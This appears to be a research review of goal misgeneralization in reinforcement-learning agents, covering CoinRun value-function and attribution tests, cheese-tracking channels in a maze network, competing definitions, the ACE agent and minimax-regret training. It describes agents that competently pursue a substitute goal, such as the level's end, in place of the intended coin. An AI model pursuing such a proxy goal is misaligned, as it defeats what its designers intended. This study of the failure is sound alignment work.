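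The pictures from the end of the level without a coin show the wall alone, which ordinary levels never do. If the value function's prediction was high only when both the coin and the wall were present, removing the coin should have lowered it. If the coin and the wall each raised the prediction separately, it should also have fallen, though by less. The measurements fit better with a network that relies almost entirely on the wall, or on something else that marks the end of the level, than with either of these explanations.

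The test could have missed a small effect. If the 950 pictures were divided evenly among four stages, each stage would have about 119 with a coin and 119 without. For two separate groups of that size, the standard error of the difference is √(2/119), or about 0.13, times the standard deviation of the predicted values, so a 95% confidence interval would extend about a quarter of a standard deviation either way. Using the same scenes with and without the coin would make the test more precise. An average can also hide effects that cancel out, such as a coin that raises the predicted value on open ground and lowers it beside a saw.

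These results do not contradict the positive attribution that Hilton and colleagues found for coins, because they studied a different network, which could have weighted the coin and the wall differently.

Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues conclude that the value function misgeneralizes by assigning high value to the end of the level instead of the coin. This reasonably describes its output, but the result would be the same whether the shared layers detected every coin and the value function ignored that information, or the shared layers did not detect moved coins at all.

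### Which pixels affect the value

The same paper includes attribution maps that show how much the predicted value would change in response to a very small change in each pixel. This gradient method is simpler than the integrated gradients used in 2020. In both ordinary and moved-coin levels, the end wall received a large attribution and stood out at least as much as the coin. The coin, enemies and saws occasionally received large attributions too.

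The team found the signs of these attributions hard to interpret. For instance, saws sometimes seemed to raise the predicted value. The team therefore considered only the size of each attribution, so a highlighted coin could be raising or lowering the value.

Two processing steps limit what the maps can show about coins. The team divided each map by its largest attribution, so a coin that looks bright in one map may affect the value less than a coin that looks faint in another. They then blurred each map with a filter that roughly averages over 5-by-5-pixel blocks, in a picture only 64 pixels wide. When the coin is beside the wall, the blur can spread the wall's attribution onto the coin, an overlap that moved-coin levels avoid.

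A gradient also measures only the effect of a tiny change, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing the coin. The maps provide a rough check on the 950-picture test, since both point to the end wall, but they add little evidence about whether the network detects the coin. An occasional response at a moved coin suggests that the coin's pixels can influence the value, though the network might respond similarly to any small bright object.

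### An end wall that the agent can pass through

In another test, Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues changed the end wall so that the character could pass through it. The value function gave its highest predictions when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would be in an ordinary level. If the policy had pursued what the value function rated highest, the team reasoned, the agent should have stopped at the wall or returned after going through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it kept moving right and passed through. The 95% upper limit on the true rate of exceptions is therefore about 2.6%.

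The team concluded that the two outputs had learned different substitute goals, with the value function favouring being at the wall and the policy favouring moving right. They describe the policy's goal as "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", meaning an unreliable substitute for another unreliable substitute for the coin.

The evidence that the policy and the value function differ is strong, but "move right" may not be the only explanation for the policy. During training the agent always approached the wall from the left, and the run ended when it touched the coin there. It could not learn what to do after passing through the wall, and it had little reason to learn to turn back. An agent that had learned to go to the wall might therefore push right on contact and keep going after passing through it. Separating the two explanations would require levels where the agent must go in some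 direction other than right to reach the end.

This test provides almost no direct evidence about the coin. But it shows that the policy moves away from the situation that the value function rates most highly, so the policy might respond to the coin even if the value function ignores it.

### What the results establish

The following table sets the evidence against the three claims. It includes the invisible-coin baseline from the revised paper, which bears on the policy.

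| Result | Does the network detect a moved coin? | Does the value function use it? | Does the policy use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin loses its attribution (2021) | Unclear, since weaker detection is only one possible cause | Some evidence against, confused by the change of game version | Not tested |
| Several features contain coins (2021) | Weak evidence that it does, depending on the surroundings | Little evidence | Not tested |
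| Same average value with and without a coin (2022) | Not tested | Good evidence against a large effect | Not tested |
| Wall stands out in pixel maps (2022) | Slight evidence that it sometimes does | The wall matters at least as much | Not tested |
| Agent runs through the wall (2022) | Not tested | The value peaks at the wall | The policy does not follow the value, but its response to coins is untested |
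| Fewer misses than the invisible-coin baseline predicts (2022) | Weak evidence that it does | Not tested | Weak evidence of a small effect, since extra deaths could also explain it |

There is reasonably good evidence that the value function relies little on a moved coin. The policy probably relies little on it too, since the agent usually runs past the coin, but the evidence for this is only behavioural. There is much less evidence on whether the shared layers detect a moved coin. No published experiment has compared their activity on the same moved-coin scenes with and without the coin.

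When Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues introduce goal misgeneralization, they write that an agent trained with the coin in a fixed position "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere" and might competently go to the wrong place. They therefore count a failure to recognize the coin as a possible cause of goal misgeneralization. People who retell the result usually assume that the agent recognizes the moved coin but prefers the end of the level.

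An agent's apparent preference can come from how it detects its goal. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, a study of a related maze experiment, compared agents' choices between a yellow gem and a red line with their choices between a green line and a red one, and found a clear correlation. Agents that seemed to prefer a shape were responding to whichever colour channel of the picture their network happened to use to detect the goal. Similarly, a CoinRun agent might seem to prefer the end of the level because its network learned to recognize the coin and the wall only as a pair.

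### Finding and moving the cheese inside a maze network

Researchers have used a maze game from the same 2021 project to test much more directly whether an agent detects the reward object and whether it uses that information. The agent is a mouse and the reward is a piece of cheese. Koch, Langosco and their colleagues trained 15 networks, each with a different range of cheese positions. The cheese was always in the top-right square for the first network, somewhere in the top-right 2 by 2 squares for the second, and so on up to 15 by 15.

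*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied the network trained with cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. In 5,239 mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was close to the point where the routes split. A shorter straight-line distance was associated with reaching the cheese even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that the agent responded to seeing the cheese nearby.

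A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels and found 11 whose activity followed the cheese around the maze. To check that this activity affected the agent's actions, they replaced it with activity from the same channels in another maze. The agent's most probable action at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influenced the policy mainly by encoding the position of the cheese, although they also carried some other information.

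As a control, the researchers did the same with 11 randomly chosen channels and measured the average change in action probabilities across each maze:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese mattered for the tracking channels but not for the others. The difference was smaller than the researchers had expected, but it was an average over every square of a maze, which gives little weight to the few squares where the agent has a real choice.

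They then edited the layer's activity by hand. Setting one of its 32,768 numbers to a large positive value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, as if the cheese were there. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

Another edit used the difference between the layer's activity with and without cheese in the same maze:

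c = a(with cheese) − a(without cheese).

Subtracting c made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, and in many mazes it had nearly the same effect as hiding the cheese from view. Adding c a second time had no effect on cheese-seeking. An edit that changes the agent's behaviour can show that the policy uses some information, but an edit that changes nothing is weaker evidence that the information is unused.

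The maze experiments show that the network detects the cheese and that the policy uses this information. No study has shown both for a coin in CoinRun. A commenter on an earlier account of the maze work asked why one of the channels should count as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, rather than as a record of where the cheese is. The edits show that the policy acts on this record, but they do not fully distinguish between the two descriptions.

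*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a follow-up on the same network, found that many channels in the last convolutional layer indicated a direction for the agent to go. These directions led to the cheese when it was in the top-right 5 by 5 squares, but often led to the top-right corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Since channels earlier in the network track the cheese, this suggests that a network can detect an object in a new place and still fail to use that information to choose the right direction. This would match Hilton's suggestion that a moved coin might be detected but have less influence in later layers.

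Failing to find a separate channel for an object is weak evidence that the network doesn't detect it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) examined a maze network from the 2021 project and found no channel in the first layer that responded specifically to the cheese. But when they grouped positions by their activity across all 64 channels of that layer, the cheese formed an identifiable group. They also found no cheese-specific channel in the second block of layers, although Mini and colleagues had found 11 channels that tracked the cheese in that part of their network. Trim and Grayston looked at only a few mazes, so their study is best read as exploratory.

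The maze results carry over to CoinRun only partly. The 5 by 5 network was trained with cheese in varying positions, so finding it was useful, whereas the CoinRun agent was trained with the coin always in the same place relative to the end of the level. The maze networks closest to CoinRun are those trained with cheese in a single square or in the 2 by 2 region. Mini and colleagues left both out of part of their analysis because neither pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 region, and they did not report whether either network still detected cheese there. Repeating the channel experiments on these two networks would be a better guide to CoinRun than the results for the 5 by 5 network.

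### The nearest equivalent in CoinRun

No published CoinRun experiment appears to have located a moved coin in the network's activity and then altered that activity. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft, comes closest. It trained a second network to simulate CoinRun, to trace how activity in the agent's network affected the agent's later actions. It then swapped directions in the agent's activity. When it replaced the direction for saws with the direction for boxes, which are safe to land on, the agent jumped onto saws much more often. When it replaced the direction for a chasm containing an island with the direction for a plain chasm, the agent died in chasms more often.

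These edits suggest that the policy uses information about saws and chasms, but the draft has placeholders where the statistics should be, so the size and reliability of the effects are unknown. Unlike the agent in the moved-coin experiment, this one had a memory. The simulated game also had plain black backgrounds and sometimes continued after the agent reached the coin. A set of slides by Chiswick, Braun and colleagues, *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, appears to cover the same project. The slides describe generating runs with especially high or low predicted value, but neither they nor the draft report an edit to a coin direction.

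The maze method could be adapted to answer Hilton's question about where the coin's effect weakens. The experimenters would take pictures from the end of ordinary levels, paint out the coin, and subtract a convolutional layer's activity without the coin from its activity with the coin, as Mini and colleagues did for cheese. They would then shift this difference to the position of a moved coin and add it to the layer's activity for a picture from the middle of a level with no coin. If this changed the predicted value or the action probabilities more than drawing a coin there did, the early layers would be responding too weakly to moved coins. If drawing a coin produced nearly the same activity as adding the difference, but neither affected the outputs, the network would be detecting the coin but the later layers would not be using that signal.

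The experimenters would first have to show that inserting the difference works at the end of a level, by adding it to the layer's activity for a picture with the coin removed. If the difference comes from the same picture, this necessarily restores the layer's original activity, so they would need to test whether a difference taken from one level has the expected effect in another. Mini and colleagues found that their cheese difference worked in other mazes only when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. They did not shift the difference to match the new position, so a CoinRun test would also have to show that shifting works.

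## Retraining with varied coin positions, and what counts as being able

If the network cannot recognize a moved coin, whether CoinRun still counts as goal misgeneralization depends on the definition. The definitions in the two 2022 papers that established the term differ in what the agent must be able to do.

### The two definitions

Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues require only low reward on the test levels and behaviour that fits an agent with some objective better than a "device", a fixed policy that pursues nothing. They tested this comparison on paths through a 20 by 20 grid. No trained network produced these paths, because the team generated them by rule. A misgeneralizing path, for example, was the shortest route to the square where the goal used to be. The results were as follows, with lower numbers in the middle columns meaning a more probable path:

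| Type of path | −log probability, agent | −log probability, device | Probability that an agent produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, path mostly random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The comparison separates purposeful from aimless movement, as intended. But the definition still classes the result as goal misgeneralization when an agent follows a rule that always leads to the old square, even though that rule involves no perception of the goal. In CoinRun, an agent that cannot recognize a moved coin could behave identically to one that recognizes it and runs past, so both would get the same label. This is consistent with the paper's introduction, which counts a failure to recognize the coin as a possible cause.

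The team's count of capability failures in CoinRun has the same limitation. They counted deaths and stuck runs on the training levels, where the coin is typically at the end, so the count cannot show whether the agent has trouble recognizing a coin in the middle of a level.

*Goal Misgeneralization* adds a condition: the model must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Shah and colleagues call a model capable of a task in a setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, relative to learning the task from scratch. Tuning could mean rewording a language model's instructions or fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of data. For CoinRun, the condition amounts to a small value of

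N_tune / N_scratch,

where N_tune is the number of training steps that the original agent needs to reach a good catch rate on moved-coin levels, and N_scratch is the number that a network with random weights needs. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional, and they set no threshold for "quickly" or "well". If a model does not meet the condition, they would call its failure one of capability.

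They apply the condition to their flight-booking assistant. It is capable of choosing the most expensive flight, because someone can make it do so by setting its weights for cost, stops and night flights to 1, 0 and 0. It is not capable of choosing the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no feature for daytime legs.

A CoinRun network with no feature for moved coins would be in a similar position, except that further training can change a neural network's features. A feature that responds only to a coin beside a wall might need just a small adjustment to respond to a coin anywhere. Poor recognition therefore does not automatically mean that the agent is incapable:

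| Original network | Label from Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues | Label from *Goal Misgeneralization* |
|---|---|---|
| Detects moved coins, and tuning is quick | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization |
| Does not detect moved coins, but tuning is quick | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization |
| Does not detect moved coins, and tuning takes as long as starting again | Goal misgeneralization | Capability failure |

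The perception question can change the label only under the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization*, and then only if poor perception makes tuning slow.

Popular accounts often overlook this distinction. *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough in AI* (Kahn, 2023) illustrates misgeneralization with the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. According to Kahn, the training data showed pedestrians only in crosswalks, so the software did not recognize a woman crossing elsewhere as a pedestrian. That is a failure of recognition, and it gives little reason to conclude that the car's goal was to reach crosswalks.

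### Agents trained with the coin in varied places

Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with the same reward rule but varied the share of training levels that had the coin in a random place. Random placement in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and went on to the end, and larger shares reduced it further.

Even at two per cent, the agent gets many attempts at levels with a randomly placed coin. If an attempt lasts about 100 steps, as in the original game, 200 million steps amount to about 2 million attempts, about 40,000 of them on such levels. Whenever the agent runs past one of those coins, it gets no reward where the value function may have predicted nearly the full reward, so each such attempt can produce a large correction.

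For *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level during training. They chose its horizontal position at random, in steps of 10% of the level's length. When the coin was limited to the rightmost 20% of the level, it was 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along, so it was short of the end in about two thirds of the levels. Agents trained on these levels could get coins placed anywhere in a level. Like the invisible-coin result, this is an average over ten agents.

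An agent could learn about coins near the start of a level from coins in the last fifth, probably because the picture is centred on the character and shows only part of the level. A coin on open ground looks much the same 30% of the way along as it does at 80%, so a response learned in one place should carry over to the other.

The maze game with the cheese required more variation than CoinRun. When Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region where the cheese could be, the agent kept heading for the corner instead until the region was quite large. The picture shows the whole maze, so the corner is always visible as an alternative target. The agent may also have to take a different route to reach the cheese, whereas in CoinRun the coin usually lies roughly on the way to the end.

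The retrained CoinRun agents show that a 64 by 64 pixel image contains enough information to find a moved coin, and that networks of this general kind can learn to use it from the coin reward alone. The coin is therefore not too small or indistinct for such a network. Since only the levels changed, the result also fits the view that the original feedback was underspecified.

The retraining result does not show what the original network could detect. The retrained agents encountered moved coins during training, which favored both detecting a coin in the middle of a level and acting on it. Training could have supplied either ability or both, and the finished agent would behave the same way in each case. For the capability condition, these experiments show that N_scratch is at most 200 million steps. Measuring N_tune requires starting with an agent trained only on ordinary levels.

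### Tuning the original agent

The basic experiment would be to continue training the original agent on moved-coin levels, record how its catch rate rises, and compare this with a network that starts from random weights. The original agent would almost certainly learn faster. It can already jump over saws and chasms, so it would have a large head start even if its network could not detect moved coins. Under a literal reading of the capability condition, the agent would then count as capable mainly because of skills that nobody disputes it has.

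A control could separate recognition from those other skills. The experimenters would tune a second copy of the agent to get an object it had never encountered, such as a purple gem about the size of the coin. Both copies can already jump, so if the coin takes fewer steps to learn than the gem, the original network probably already had some useful information about coins. If the two take equally long, the network's response to coins at the end of a level gave it no advantage. Testing several objects would be better, because a gem could happen to be easier or harder to see than a coin.

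The experimenters could also freeze the layers shared by the policy and the value function, and tune only the smaller policy network on top of them. If the agent then learned to pursue moved coins about as well as a fully tuned agent, the frozen layers must already have carried enough information to locate the coins. If it failed, the layers might lack that information or encode it in a form that the policy network could not easily use.

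### The ACE agent

The closest published result comes from Armstrong and colleagues, who adapted an agent to levels where the coin had been moved. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), received 50 of these levels with no reward and no information about what would earn one. According to Kahn, ACE looks for differences between the new levels and the training levels and uses them to form rival hypotheses about the objective.

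The team's forum announcement, *alignment can improve generalisation through more robustly*, describes this as reinterpreting the old training data. The new levels show that getting the coin and going right don't always coincide. ACE then shows a person two pictures, one that would earn a high reward under each rule, and the person chooses between them. This choice provides one bit of information about the goal, and the person needs to know which goal the designers intended. The team also tested a "prudent" version that skips the choice and pursues both objectives.

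With the human choice, the ACE agent caught the coin on 71.70% of moved-coin levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. If each agent played 50,000 levels, this 12.57-point gap is about 42 times its standard error, so chance in the choice of levels cannot explain it. The prudent version of the ACE agent caught the coin on 65.42% of levels.

Better survival could account for some of the gain, but survival is not the issue on one level in the announcement. There, the standard agent stays at the end wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent jumps back and gets the coin, which suggests that it responds to the coin's position. The team chose this level to show the contrast, so it is evidence that the ACE agent can turn back for a coin, but not of how often it does.

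Whether this counts as quick tuning depends on the weights that the ACE agent started with. Neither the announcement nor Kahn's article gives this detail, but the amount of training is a strong clue. The ACE agent had 100,000 further steps, compared with 200 million for the standard agent. With the PPO settings of Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues, each round of updates uses eight batches of 2,048 steps, so 100,000 steps would allow only about six rounds. Armstrong and colleagues may have used different settings, but a network starting from random weights could hardly learn to cross chasms and avoid monsters in so few steps, let alone outperform the standard agent. The ACE agent very probably started from the weights of the standard agent or a similar one.

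If it did, there is a good case for calling the standard agent capable under the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization*. The case is not conclusive, because the ACE agent still failed to get the coin on more than a quarter of the levels, and an agent trained from the start with randomly placed coins might do much better. The result also doesn't show that the original network detected moved coins before ACE changed it. The network could have learned to do so during the 100,000 steps, and ACE may have used a separate network to learn what a coin looks like. A gem control would help here too.

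Independent checking is difficult because the method is proprietary. Armstrong co-founded Aligned AI, the company behind ACE, and is its chief technology officer. According to Kahn, the company had a patent pending in 2023 and had recently raised $730,000 at a $24 million valuation, and its chief executive suggested uses in robotics and content moderation. Silicon Canals' *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI* reproduces a company press release promoting the CoinRun result. This commercial interest is a reason to want a replication by another team, with the starting weights stated, though it does not make the figures wrong.

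### Training methods that look for separating levels

Varying the coin's position is easy for someone who already suspects that it matters. More recent work looks for training methods that find the relevant levels automatically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes training on levels where the agent does much worse than it could. These tend to include "distinguishing" levels, where pursuing a substitute goal can mean sacrificing the true one.

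The measure they use is regret. For a policy π on a level θ, it is

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

the best return that any policy could expect on the level minus the return that this policy can expect. Suppose that a skilled agent could touch a moved coin at step 80, for a return of 9.23. An agent that runs past it gets 0, so its regret on that level is 9.23. On an ordinary level, an equally skilled agent that runs to the end has a regret of about 0.

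Standard training aims for a high average return over a fixed mixture of levels. If 2% of the levels have a moved coin like this one, and the agent misses 40% of those coins, its average regret is 0.02 × 0.4 × 9.23, or about 0.07 out of 10. Training that stops within 0.07 of the best possible average could therefore produce an agent that ignores the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy pursuing the substitute goal can be close to optimal in training when levels that separate the two goals are rare enough. The theorem shows only that such a failure is possible, so it is compatible with the success of 2% random placement in CoinRun.

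Their alternative is to minimize the worst regret that an adversary can cause by choosing the levels:

min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ),

where Λ is a mixture of levels. An adversary facing an agent that ignores the coin would choose levels where it misses the coin, and the average regret would rise from 0.07 to about 9. The agent can reduce it only by learning to get the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best possible result on this measure is also within ε of optimal on any mixture of the available levels. That version assumes that the policy has full information about the level. When it sees only part of the level, as in CoinRun, the guarantee has to allow for regret that no single policy could avoid.

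They tested the idea in three grid worlds that they built themselves, not in CoinRun. In each, they varied the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%, with additional tests at zero and 100%, and then tested the agents on separating levels only. The table shows roughly how large the share had to be before standard training avoided the failure:

| Grid world | True goal | Substitute goal | Share needed |
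|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

In two of the three, 2% would not have been enough, which suggests that the CoinRun figure is not a general rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the CoinRun experiment did not test any share between zero and 2%, so the share below which random placement stops working there is unknown.

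The regret-based methods generally worked even when separating levels were rarer. In the world where the cheese was usually in the corner, all of them succeeded when 1% of levels were separating, and some succeeded with fewer. The most successful method combined an adversary that edits levels with an exact calculation of the best possible return. It was highly robust in all three worlds at every share of separating levels above zero, but that calculation is not normally available. When the same adversary used estimates based on the agent's own attempts instead, it did worse than standard training in the keys-and-chests world. Chests are scarce in that world's separating levels, so the agent seldom achieved a high return by chance, which made the estimates misleading.

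Perception is also much easier in these grid worlds than in CoinRun. The agent receives a 15 by 15 grid of yes-or-no values in several channels instead of a colour picture, so it does not have to pick out the cheese from pixels. The failures are therefore unlikely to be caused by difficulty seeing the object, although a network can still fail to use a channel. For the same reason, the experiments do not show how well an adversary would work when the agent also has to learn what the object looks like.

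Applying the method to the original CoinRun set-up would be harder still, because the share of separating levels there was zero. An adversary that only replays levels from the training mixture would never find a moved coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the level-editing adversary could prevent the failure even at a share of zero, if its edits could create separating levels. In CoinRun, someone would have to let the adversary move the coin. They would not need to know in advance that the coin's position mattered, but they would need a reward that is right in the new levels. The coin reward is right in those levels, but with the end reward the agent would still learn to run past the coin, however often the adversary moved it.
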